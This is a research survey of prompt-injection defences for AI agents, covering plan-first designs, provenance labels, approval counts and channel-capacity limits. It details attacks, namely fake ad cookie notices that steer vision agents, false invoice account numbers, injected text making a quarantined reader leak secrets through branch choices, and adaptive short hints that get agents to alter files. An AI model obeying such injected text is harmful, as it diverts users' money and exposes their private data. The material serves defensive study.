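| Of 339 with automatic scoring | 60 (17.7%) | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) |
| Of all 369, counting 30 as solved by default | 90 (24.4%) | 81 (22.0%) | 107 (29.0%) |

The reported improvement is from 24.4% to 29.0%. With one attempt each, the plan-first version solved 15% fewer of the scored tasks than the undefended one. That is a small loss for the protection, but the plan-first version had help from a much larger model, which wrote its plans.

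The planner seems to matter more than the vision model. Foerster and colleagues tested the plan-first design on the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved undefended, and three vision models of very different strengths all solved between 65% and 68% within five attempts. When they varied the planner on 17 tasks, the best, GPT-5, solved 12 within five attempts and the two weakest solved 4. The planner's instructions also mattered. With UI-TARS as the vision model, the planner solved 25 of the 60 tasks on the first attempt when it followed observe-verify-act, and 4 with only basic instructions. All the planners date from 2025, so a current model would probably do better.

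The plan-first agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one. Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides, a Microsoft design that asks the planner for one step at a time and hides most results from it. Fides solved about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, because it sends the planner the full history at every step. Over 17 tasks, model fees were $5.40 for the CaMeL version and $76.07 for Fides.

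### Branch steering

A planner that can't see the screen has to include instructions for whatever might appear on it, and an attacker can exploit those instructions. For example, a plan might include the instruction "if there is a cookie notice, click 'accept'". An attacker buys advertising space on a website and fills it with a fake cookie notice. The vision model reports a cookie notice and gives its position, the program clicks on it, and the browser opens the attacker's page. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker adds no action to the plan but uses the vision model's mistake to send the program down a branch that was already there.

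They also built a subtler version that alters an advertisement's pixels so that the vision model picks the wrong link elsewhere on the page and gives a plausible reason for its choice. They needed full access to UI-TARS's internals to do this, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could do the same to a closed commercial model.

The damage from branch steering depends on what the plan contains, because no deception can add an action that the plan lacks. A single deception can send the agent to the wrong website or make the task fail. An attacker can steal money only if the plan already includes a payment. If the agent pays through a graphical screen, the attacker also has to deceive the vision model at least twice in a consistent way, for example about the recipient field and the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that reads something and then sends something. The invoice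 task is one of the worse cases because its plan always includes a payment, and the assistant pays through a function instead of a screen, so one false account number is enough to steal the money.

The same limit applies to teams of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a system in which a parent agent can delegate to child agents, each with its own planner. The combined plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, but untrusted data can still determine which of its branches runs.

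Foerster and colleagues tested two defences against branch steering, neither of which stopped the altered-pixel attack. In the first, another model compares each proposed click with the underlying structure of the web page, where advertisements often carry a label. It flagged 6 of 10 imitation notices in simple advertisements but raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. More elaborate advertisements can contain their own page code, which lets an attacker replace the label. The second defence therefore adds a model from a different company that looks at the screenshot as well. It flagged 5 of 10 imitations in the elaborate advertisements, raised false alarms on 3 of the 17 harmless tasks, and brought total token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

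These samples are very small, but almost all the false alarms were genuine cookie notices that the checkers classified as fake. Foerster and colleagues conclude that a narrowly targeted check misses other kinds of deception and a broader one blocks too much legitimate work.

A later paper, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), treats the problem as a separate security requirement. Control-flow integrity means the agent takes no action outside the plan. Data-flow integrity means the outcome stays within what the user authorised, whichever branch runs and whatever values the actions receive. Only data-flow integrity would protect the invoice payment, but it is harder to enforce because the user's request doesn't contain the right account number.

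### Tasks whose steps are in the email

*Trident* (2026) describes a request that no planner could turn into a fixed list of actions without first reading the email it refers to. The user's manager, Jane, has forwarded a caterer's email about a team event. The email contains an invoice and a few other requests, and the user tells the assistant to "take care of what it asks for".

The paper grades requests by how much they leave to outside content. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" leaves nothing to it. The caterer request leaves part of the plan open but specifies the sender, the subject and the account the payment comes from. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to find the instructions, and for such requests no policy can always distinguish what the user intended from what an attacker wants.

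The original invoice task is easier for a planner than the caterer request, because the user has named the action and the email supplies only the values. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an AgentDojo task that asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The agent can work out from the request alone that it must read the file and then send money. The paper counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring planning along the way. *Trident* repeats another team's count of 20 tasks that depend on data. On either count, AgentDojo is a weak test of what plan-first designs give up.

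Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks in which new steps emerge as the agent works. A checkout page might ask the agent to log in first, for instance, or a site might email a one-time code. They tested several defences with four models and no attacks:

| Design | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No defence | 52–60% with three models, 10% with Llama 3.3 |
| CaMeL, which fixes the whole program in advance | 0% with all four |
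| Tool Filter, which fixes only the set of allowed tools | 2–8% |
| DRIFT, which plans first but can validate departures from the plan | 12–37% |

*Trident* reports similar results on its own benchmark of 45 tasks, 43 of which have a plan that depends partly on the content the agent reads. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, CaMeL completed 7.4% of runs, compared with about 86% for an undefended agent. No attack on CaMeL succeeded. But fixing the plan in advance doesn't explain all of the failures. Across 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, most of which included an attack, CaMeL completed the task in 116. In 574 runs, its data policy blocked a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call carried nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the model that reads untrusted text failed to extract what the program needed.

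These results look much worse than those of Foerster and colleagues, who concluded that computer tasks depend less on incoming data than they seem to. The two findings are compatible because a planner can guess that a website might show a cookie notice and write a branch for it, but it can't guess that a caterer will ask for a list of dietary needs. It could write a branch for everything a caterer might plausibly request, but each branch would add an action that an attacker's email could trigger. *Trident* instead lets the planner revise its plan using restricted answers about the email.

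*Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains a model to write injections automatically, acknowledges that its method relies on the agent choosing tools in response to what it reads. A plan-first agent prevents this by committing to its actions beforehand, but the paper objects that such an agent also loses the flexibility that makes agents useful.

### Using the plan as a check

A developer can also let the agent read and act as usual, and use a plan made in isolation to judge what it does. PlanGuard works this way. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, give an isolated planner the user's request and the list of tools, from which it produces a reference set of expected actions. A gate then compares every tool call with the set before it runs:

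1. If the call matches an expected action exactly, it goes ahead.
2. If the set doesn't include that tool at all, the gate blocks the call.
3. If the tool is in the set but the values differ, a language model judges whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" for "last_week", or a sign of manipulation.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 injection cases. To make the attacks succeed often enough to measure the defence, they told the agent in its system prompt to carry out any command it found in a tool's output. The attack success rate was 72.8% without PlanGuard and zero with it. The first two rules alone also stopped every attack, but they blocked 27% of harmless actions in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the language model in the third step cut these rates to about 1% and 3%.

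InjecAgent suits this kind of defence because it pairs simple user tasks with unrelated attacks, and those tasks never depend on what a tool returns. Gong and Deng acknowledge that PlanGuard is weak on requests like "Pay the bill in the email". The planner can confirm that a payment is expected, but it has nothing to check the account number against. PlanGuard also compares calls with an unordered set, so the published rules would not stop an agent from making an approved payment twice.

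*SIEVE* (2025) uses a stricter reference, a graph that records the order of the expected calls and the source of each value. If the graph specifies that the account number comes from a particular field of an earlier result, the gate rejects a number from anywhere else. This would stop an attacker who plants a number elsewhere, but not one who uses a false invoice to put it in the right field. SIEVE can also update the graph during the task after approving a change.

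*ActGuard* (2026) predicts one step ahead instead of making a full plan, on the grounds that nobody can predict a whole task at the start. At each step, the agent chooses an action and predicts which tools it might need next. ActGuard then checks the next action against that prediction, treating it as evidence rather than a strict list of what the agent may do. Since the agent makes the prediction before it sees the result of its current action, an injection in that result can't affect the prediction. But the agent bases later predictions on everything it has read so far, so an injection that delays its harmful action by one step could influence both the action and the prediction used to judge it.

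## A reader without tools and labels on what it reads

Fixing the plan in advance limits which actions an agent can take, but an attacker can still alter the values those actions use. Some designs try to control the values as well by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, recording where each value came from, and checking that record before an action runs.

### Two models and a controller

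*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides an assistant into two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The planner takes the user's request and has tools, but it never sees untrusted content. The quarantined reader, the assessor in this design, reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Willison advises designers to assume that it could "go rogue at any moment". The controller runs the tools and stores their results under names such as VAR1.

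The invoice task would take four steps:

1. The planner requests a mail search for "supplier invoice". The controller runs the search, stores the emails as VAR1 and gives the planner only that name.
2. The planner requests the account number and the amount from VAR1. The controller puts the emails into the reader's prompt and stores the two answers as VAR2 and VAR3.
3. The planner requests a payment of VAR3 to VAR2. The controller fills in the values and makes the transfer.
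4. The planner writes a confirmation message containing the same names, and the controller displays it with the values filled in.

Willison allowed one exception to the rule that the planner never receives the reader's output. If the reader must choose from a fixed list of categories, the planner may receive its choice once software confirms that it is on the list.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection. The user also eventually sees the reader's output, so an injection could make the reader encode private data as gibberish and promise the user a funny picture for pasting it into a certain website.

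Step 3 has the same gap as any fixed plan, because the controller pays into whatever account the reader reports. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, gives the example of a request to send Bob a document. The assistant has to look up Bob's address in meeting notes. An attacker who can add text to the notes can make the reader return a different address, and the assistant then sends the document as planned, but to the wrong recipient.

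Hiding the emails from the planner can remove a chance to catch the fraud. An undivided agent that reads two emails with different account numbers for one supplier might notice the conflict and ask the user about it. The planner can't do this because it sees only the name VAR2.

### Tracing a payment through CaMeL

The DeepMind paper's answer is CaMeL, which keeps the two models and adds provenance labels. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values it computed from which others.

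Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the two parts of a CaMeL label. "Sources" records where a value came from, and "readers" records who may see it. A value computed from others inherits their labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a standard rule for this. If z is computed from x and y, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

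readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Anyone who could have influenced either of two inputs could have influenced a result derived from both, but only people who may read both inputs may read the result. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

Just before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function written in advance. The policy receives the name of the tool, the values and their labels, and returns "allowed" or "denied" with a reason. For example, CaMeL's policy for changing a password allows the call only if the new password came from a trusted source. A similar policy for payments would be:

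```
if is_trusted(account_number) and is_trusted(amount):
    return Allowed()
return Denied("The payment details do not come from the user.")
```

In the invoice task, the search words are labeled trusted because they come from the user's request, and the emails are labeled untrusted because they come from outside senders. When the reader extracts the account number and the amount, the interpreter gives both values the emails' label, whatever the reader writes. The program then calls the payment function, and the policy denies the call because the values come from an untrusted source. CaMeL can also ask the user to approve such a call. The check doesn't use a language model, so the wording of an email can't change its result.

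The correct account number would have the same label, because it also came from an outside sender's email. The label therefore doesn't show whether a number belongs to the supplier. To pay any invoice automatically, the policy needs something trusted to compare the number with, such as the user's list of saved payees. Software could then pay known accounts and ask the user about new ones. It would ask about the false number, and the outcome would depend on whether the user called the supplier or clicked "approve".

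A list of payees does not prevent every diverted payment. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into gates. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded against undefended agents 44% to 47% of the time. With the gate in place, no attack succeeded by AgentDojo's measure, but injections still diverted some payments to other payees the user already had.

CaMeL also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an account number is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own computer could act as the reader. The company that hosts the planner would then never see the emails.

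### Planning one step at a time

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program in advance. In Fides, which Costa and colleagues designed at Microsoft, the planner can get some information from each result before it chooses the next call.

Fides also labels the planner's context, meaning everything the planner has seen so far. The context starts out trusted. When a tool returns a result, software compares each piece's label with the context's. It shows the planner any piece that wouldn't lower the context's trust level and hides the rest behind names. For an email, the planner might see the date and the sender's address but only names for the subject and body.

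The planner can pass a hidden value to a tool by name, query the quarantined reader about it, or open it. Opening it adds the raw text to the context, which is then treated as untrusted for the rest of the task. This does no harm if the only remaining step is to answer the user, but it blocks most later actions. Fides can also return a tightly restricted answer, such as yes or no, to the planner under a looser rule.

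Costa and colleagues build their policies from two conditions:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and any value the policy names, came from trusted information.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send information only to people whom its label lists as readers.

Developers can apply the first condition selectively. For instance, a policy for sending messages might require a trusted recipient but allow the text to come from a web search.

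The policy for money transfers in the AgentDojo tests was looser than CaMeL's example. It checked whether the planner was in a trusted context when it decided to make the transfer, and ignored the labels on the account number and amount. In the invoice task, the planner would decide to pay because the user asked it to, the false account number would stay hidden behind a name, and the transfer would go through. Fides could enforce a stricter policy, but that would also block payment of the genuine invoice.

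### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, comparing it with an undefended agent and with a simpler defence in which one model reads everything and the software adds labels and policies. Nikolaou and colleagues later ran CaMeL on the same benchmark without attacks. The costs below come from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the Microsoft group. Except for the CaMeL row and the attack counts, the figures are averages of the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

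| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | GPT-4o | 84% | 152 | – |
| One model, with labels and policies | GPT-4o | 42% | 0 | 0.7 cents |
| Fides | GPT-4o | 50% | 0 | 2.2 cents |
| Undefended | o1 | 84% | – | – |
| One model, with labels and policies | o1 | 44% | – | – |
| Fides | o1 | 61% | – | – |
| CaMeL | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | – | – |

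Labels and policies alone halved the number of completed tasks, because once the model read an untrusted email, the policies blocked most of what it needed to do next. Hiding text behind names recovered some of the loss, and more of it with o1, which was better at working with the names.

The loss was greatest on tasks that depend on outside content. GPT-4o completed 99% of the banking tasks without a defense and 53% with Fides. Costa and colleagues found that 44% of these tasks require the agent to see what a tool returned before it can choose its actions. Many of them involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

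CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, its policies allowed the program, but the program didn't do what the user wanted. Nikolaou and colleagues expect a stronger planner to reduce that number. In at least 17 more, a policy blocked the program. Policies were a bigger obstacle in the *Trident* tests, where most tasks depended on the content the agent read.

On AgentDojo, the zeros for attacks follow almost automatically from the labels and policies. They don't depend on how persuasive the attack text is, which is an advantage over defences that rely on a model to resist it. But AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data wouldn't have a list of which fields attackers will use.

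AgentDojo also scored three attacks on Fides as successful, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after checking them by hand. The benchmark counts some attacks as successful as soon as the agent requests a forbidden call, even if the policy then blocks it. Another attack makes the agent tell the user that a place is gorgeous and worth a visit. Fides doesn't try to stop this, because the injection changes only the text of the answer. Software could show the user that the text came from an untrusted source, but the user would still have to decide whether to believe it.

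An action can also comply with every policy and still be unjustified. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden, but the amounts were visible and trusted. The planner saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without opening the description.

### How many approvals the policies require

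The software can ask the user to approve a denied call instead of ending the task. Kolluri and colleagues point out that many commercial agents already ask before every consequential action. Labels can reduce the number of these questions, since the software needs to ask only about calls that fail a policy.

They also built Prudentia, a version of Fides that tries to avoid such questions. Its planner can see the policies and labels, and is supposed to explain why it needs to open a hidden value before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole piece of text, which then counts as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential action, opening it without endorsement leads to ten approval requests, while endorsing it takes one.

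With GPT-5 as the planner, the results on AgentDojo were:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 35% | 72% | 52 |
| One model, with labels and policies | 43% | 72% | 40 |
| Fides | 57% | 79% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 73% | 80% | 7 |

The totals cover only the tasks each agent completed, so an agent that fails more often can appear to need fewer approvals. Even so, Prudentia completed the most tasks and needed the fewest approvals, though this depended on the planner. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 24 approvals, compared with 8 for Fides, and completed fewer tasks than Fides without any approval. With the two other models, o3-mini and o4-mini, Prudentia again needed the fewest approvals. It cost about 4.7 cents per task with GPT-4o, roughly twice as much as Fides.

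On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. But the user's tasks there were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the agent to read what strangers have written.

These experiments count interruptions and assume that people answer them correctly. The approvals came from runs without attacks, in which the simulated user always agreed. Kolluri and colleagues assume that in runs with attacks, a person would notice and refuse any harmful call. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" on everything as fast as possible, and later gave the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. It is easier for a user to take seven questions seriously than 52, but each endorsement covers more. Endorsing the email with the false account number makes that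 number trusted, so the payment goes through without another question.

The scope of an approval matters too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that needs approval each time it sends a message. Alice approves her reply, but before sending it, the assistant follows an injected instruction and tries to send her private data. If her approval covers the next message whatever it contains, the private data goes out and her reply is blocked. If it covers only the exact text and recipient she saw, the software blocks the injected message.

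### Secrets that escape through a branch

Labels follow values from one step to the next, but a program can also reveal information through its choice of which step to run. In Dongol's example, a plan reads Alice's private notes and an email from an attacker, queries the quarantined reader about both, and sends the attacker a reply.

The simplest version has no labels, and the plan sends the reader's answer itself. That answer should depend only on the email, but an injection can make the reader quote the notes.

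The next version adds labels like CaMeL's. The notes are labeled private, so the answer is too, and the policy blocks it. This keeps Alice's secret safe however the reader behaves, but the policy would also block an honest answer, because it would have the same label.

In the third version, the plan doesn't send the answer. It uses the answer to choose between two fixed replies:

```
notes  = read_notes()             # private
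email  = read_email()             # from the attacker
answer = ask_reader(notes, email) # private

if answer == 1:
    send(attacker, 1)             # public
else:
    send(attacker, 0)             # public
```

The numbers 1 and 0 in the last lines were written into the program before it read anything, so they are public and both calls pass the policy. The attacker can use the email to instruct the reader to answer 1 exactly when the notes contain a 1. The attacker then learns from the reply whether the notes contain a 1, even though no private value was sent.

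An attacker who could repeat the trick with a different question each time could learn a six-digit code from only 20 replies. Realistic plans can reveal information in the same way. For example, an assistant might accept or decline a meeting depending on the reader's answer about the user's calendar, and the sender would learn something from either reply.

Unlike in branch steering, both branches can be harmless here, and the choice between them carries the secret.

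CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this channel by also labelling values according to the conditions that control them. Both replies in the example would then become private, and the policy would refuse to send either. Dongol models the normal mode in the example and leaves the strict one for future work. The drawback of stricter labelling is that it blocks more legitimate replies.

Costa and colleagues accept the leak in Fides as a practical compromise, because closing it completely would essentially bar an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects once it had read anything secret. For example, an email assistant would be of little use if it could never send mail after opening the inbox.

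### What researchers have proved

Costa and colleagues prove that labels like those in Fides can enforce explicit secrecy. This means that if the same sequence of actions is carried out on two versions of the user's data that differ only in their secrets, everything publicly visible comes out the same. Because the sequence is fixed, the guarantee doesn't cover what an attacker could learn from seeing which actions the agent chose. It also doesn't cover clues from timing or message length, and it assumes that the labels are correct and that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy.

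CaMeL's designers argued that it is secure because of how it is built, but they did not give a formal proof. Dongol supplies proofs for small models of this kind of agent, using the proof checker Isabelle/HOL. The proofs are about 31,600 lines long and were written with help from Anthropic's Claude.

Dongol's standard, relative security, compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same policies but never obeys untrusted content. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same content, the user's secrets differ, and the attacker sees different results. An agent is relatively secure if, for each of its leaks, the reference agent could also have revealed the difference between the same two secrets, perhaps in response to a different email.

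The standard uses this comparison because useful agents disclose some things on purpose. Suppose a user wants an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that makes it send the calendar reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't have, but one that makes it add a password reset code reveals more, because no genuine request would have produced the code. The example with the two fixed replies fails the standard because the reference agent's answer never depends on the notes.

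The basic definition is sometimes too permissive. Suppose the reference agent lets an attacker guess a secret and replies whether the guess is right. The real agent would then count as secure even if an injection made it send the entire secret, because for any two secrets, the attacker could have told them apart with some guess. Dongol therefore adds a stricter definition in which the reference agent's input can't depend on the secret.

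The most general result concerns a simple rule. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the software revokes every tool that an injection could call, and never gives those tools back. Dongol proves that this makes every plan relatively secure, however the model interprets the attacker's text, under several assumptions:

- Each injection triggers a single call.
- The moment at which the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or on whether the software refused an earlier call.
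- Every call and every read goes through the software that enforces the rule.
- The attacker can't see refused calls or the timing of the agent's steps.

The rule would stop the user's mail from leaking, but it would also stop the assistant from paying any invoice it had to read first. The proof covers only leaks of information. Dongol explicitly excludes attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything, so a payment to a thief doesn't count as a failure. The result for labels is narrower still because it covers only one plan, though it holds for anything the quarantined reader might do.

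### Who writes the policies

These guarantees all depend on somebody labelling the data and writing a policy for each tool. The DeepMind paper acknowledges that CaMeL's users have to specify policies and keep them up to date. Willison finds this worrying because, after two decades of work on application security, he still hadn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

In research, the people who write the policies usually know the benchmark that will test them. For *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system that authorises each tool call while an agent runs, the researchers listed the purposes for which an agent could use each AgentDojo tool and marked the inputs that needed protection. They based these rules on the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks, then froze them before running any attacks. This kept them from tuning the rules to the attacks, but they still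 had the user tasks in advance, and a company can't list everything its users will ask for.

CaMeL's policies also look at only one call at a time. A security team might want a rule that every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or passed on, and no check on a single call can establish that. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before anything runs. It converts the program into a finite map of its possible states and uses a standard tool called a model checker to test every path through the map. The rules are formulas of temporal logic, such as

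AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

Here AG means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means the value may have come from an untrusted source. The invoice program breaks this rule on its last step, so CaMeLoT would reject it before the assistant searched the inbox. The model checker also returns the path that leads to the violation, which the planner can use to repair the program, for instance by taking the account number from the user's saved payees.

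This early check could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in full. Most of the others depend on facts that are unknown until the program runs, such as who has access to a shared file. In a separate test with seven rules for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven programs that broke them, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose rules beyond CaMeL's capabilities, so the test shows what the extra check can express but doesn't measure how often it would matter.

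CaMeLoT can also derive some rules from the user's request. A language model picks from a fixed set of rule types, such as "this action must happen" or "this action may happen only after that one". Ordinary software then rejects any proposed rule that names an unknown tool and turns the rest into formulas. This reduces the work of writing rules for each task, but the language model can still misinterpret what the user wanted or leave something out.

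People also leave things out of policies. In one of the *NOMOS* travel tests, an injection made the agent email the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned in the request. The gate let the message through because the written policy didn't forbid it.

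## How much the reader may tell the planner

In the dual LLM pattern, the planner can hardly adapt to what the emails contain, because it sees little more than names such as VAR2. If the reader could report back in free text, the planner could adapt, but an attacker who controlled the reader could write to the planner directly. Several recent designs fall between these two options.

### Counting the possible messages

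Suppose the inbox holds eight emails, and the planner asks the reader whether the user owes anyone money and which email is the most relevant. The first question has two possible answers and the second has eight, so the reader can send 2 × 8 = 16 different messages. An attacker who controls the reader can choose only among those 16.

The usual measure of such a channel is its capacity in bits:

capacity = log₂(number of possible messages)

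*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this formula to the interface where ordinary software receives a language model's output. A choice among sixteen possible messages carries 4 bits. The bits add up over a task, so ten such exchanges carry 40 bits, enough for about a trillion possible sequences. A single 100-character free-text field, with 95 options for each character, allows about 10^198 messages. The low-bandwidth oracle restricts a machine's answers to its operators for the same reason.

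Even a few possible messages can be too many if one of them triggers a harmful step. Suppose the planner pays whichever invoice the reader picks, and the attacker's false invoice is the sixth email. The attacker only needs the reader to answer "yes" and "email six". With 16 possible messages, a designer can go through them one by one, find the worst thing each could lead to, and restrict that step, which nobody can do for 10^198.

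*Trident* combines a limit on messages with a limit on harm. Besides the planner and the reader, it has a third model, which writes the rules for the task from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. When the reader answers a question that has a fixed list of answers, ordinary software shows the answer to the planner and deducts its capacity from a budget, β. A separate budget, σ, covers signals such as a failed query or a refused call, because an attacker can cause these too and the planner reacts to them. For a given user request, and with the models' randomness held fixed, the attacker can choose between at most

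2^(β+σ)

sequences of visible actions. With β = 4 and σ = 2, that is 64. The proof checker Lean verifies the proof of this limit, which holds even if all three models misbehave.

Rules that an administrator writes in advance limit the harm, and no task can override them. In the caterer example, the agent may make one payment of at most $5,000, to an account from the company's own vendor records. A line in the email announcing new bank details therefore cannot send the money to a new account. The email can still influence which of the three vendors on file gets the money. It can also inflate the amount up to $5,000, because no trusted record contains the right figure.

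With four different models, *Trident* completed 54% to 74% of its benchmark tasks while under attack. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the calls the software referred for approval.

### Numbers and choices instead of text

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) restricts the kind of data the reader may return instead of counting bits. The reader may return whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote beforehand. It can return several of these at once, but software caps the length of any list it returns, since a long list of numbers could encode text.

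One argument for letting the reader send the planner a number is that a number can't contain an instruction. This protection is looser than a budget on how much information the reader may send, because a whole number with no upper limit can carry any amount of information. It works as long as the planner treats a number such as 7305 as a line number and doesn't try to decode it.

They built three agents, each with and without the restriction:

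| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent looks for a product that matches the user's request. In a product review, the attacker claims that the item is a banned substance and orders the agent to leave the page. In the restricted version, the reader gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The planner sees the median scores and the number of reviews. One malicious review among many can hardly move a median, but an attacker who posts enough reviews can. Both versions failed almost four-fifths of the tasks, so this test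 would barely show a loss of usefulness.

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email with someone who may be malicious. The reader converts that person's emails into a list of proposed time slots, and a description of the meeting stays hidden from the planner. An attack counted as successful if the agent's replies contained a marker phrase from the private event descriptions. The other person can still learn when the user is free by proposing times, as in any scheduling conversation.

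Bug fixing was much harder to fit into numbers and lists. Anyone can file a report on a public code repository, so the reader investigates the report and returns a bug category, an estimate of how complex the fix is, and a list of suspicious places in the code, given as file and line numbers. A model that hasn't seen the report uses this to write three repair plans. A judge that has seen the report returns only the number of the best plan, and a third model then makes the repair.

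This agent solved about a third fewer tasks than the undefended one. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the importance of natural language in real bug reports. A report often explains what the program should have done, and a line number can't convey that. The researchers also had to test considerably to find a workable format, and other kinds of task would need their own formats.

The restriction doesn't stop false evidence. An attacker can still make the reader point to irrelevant code, and Jacob and colleagues list this kind of deception as a limitation.

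### Hints of 100 characters

Some of the same researchers later returned to free text but kept it very short. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) pairs an Explore Agent, which reads the bug report but can't act, with a Safe Agent, which runs commands but never sees the report. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at everything the Safe Agent has done. If the Safe Agent lacks a fact it needs for its next action, the Explore Agent sends a hint of up to 100 characters. Otherwise it sends nothing.

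The idea comes from residual coding, a compression technique that transmits only what the receiver can't predict. The Explore Agent doesn't have to fit the whole report into one message, and the Safe Agent can change its approach when a test fails. Another model screens each hint for injections, and the Safe Agent's prompt includes a warning that hints are untrusted.

On 232 debugging tasks with GPT-5.2, the undefended agent solved 61.2%, and 97.0% of attacks on it succeeded. Twin Agent solved 62.5%, and no attack succeeded. A version in which the acting agent got no information from the report solved none of the tasks. On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent and 30.9% for CaMeL, and it cut attack success from 41.5% to 0.1%. Completion of the workplace chat tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, but gains on other tasks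 offset this. For debugging, Twin Agent cost about twice as much as the undefended agent.

In exchange, the design gives up any formal guarantee. There are 10^198 possible hints, too many for counting them to give a useful bound. Twin Agent relies instead on the observation that short injections rarely persuade the newest models. The 100-character limit applies to each hint separately, so an attacker can send several hints over a long task.

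Hu and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack. They used an automated search to find 20 hints that might make the Safe Agent alter or delete a file. They then added an instruction to the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one of these hints word for word, and it always did. In 57 of the 232 tasks, at least one malicious hint got past the screening model. In 11 of those 57 (4.7% of all tasks), the Safe Agent carried out the attack.

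One of the successful hints was a claim that a file was failing to load because a required string was missing from its end. This is false evidence more than an order, and the Safe Agent searched the code for confirmation before it went wrong. Hu and colleagues reran the 11 failures five times each, and the agent did not fail again, so they consider the failures random. But if every run had a 4.7% chance of failing, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no failures in 55 reruns. Even if the failures are random, an attacker who can file many bug reports may need only one.

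When the limit was raised from 50 to 200 characters, the agent solved more tasks and more attacks succeeded, though the solved tasks were measured on only 20 examples. The debugging tests also treat the repository as trusted, and the Safe Agent reads the output of its own commands directly, so an injection hidden in a code comment would reach it without passing through a hint.

### Memory that outlasts a request

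A planner that never reads untrusted text during one request may still read it during the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant on Monday to find an invoice from a company called Acme and remember the details. The invoice contains a malicious instruction and the attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice. If the assistant loads its saved notes into the planner's context, the planner reads untrusted text from the invoice.

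SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its provenance label and a description. The planner sees only the description, which covers the result's format, purpose and meaning, and which request produced it. The planner wrote the purpose and meaning before any tool ran, so the attacker's text can't be in them. On Tuesday, the planner can recognise the stored invoice and include it in a plan without reading it. When the plan runs, the account number comes back with its original label. If the rules require a trusted account number, the software rejects the payment just as it would have on Monday, whether or not the invoice is genuine.

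To test this, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into a conversation of two to five requests:

| What the planner sees of earlier results | Label checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and values | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
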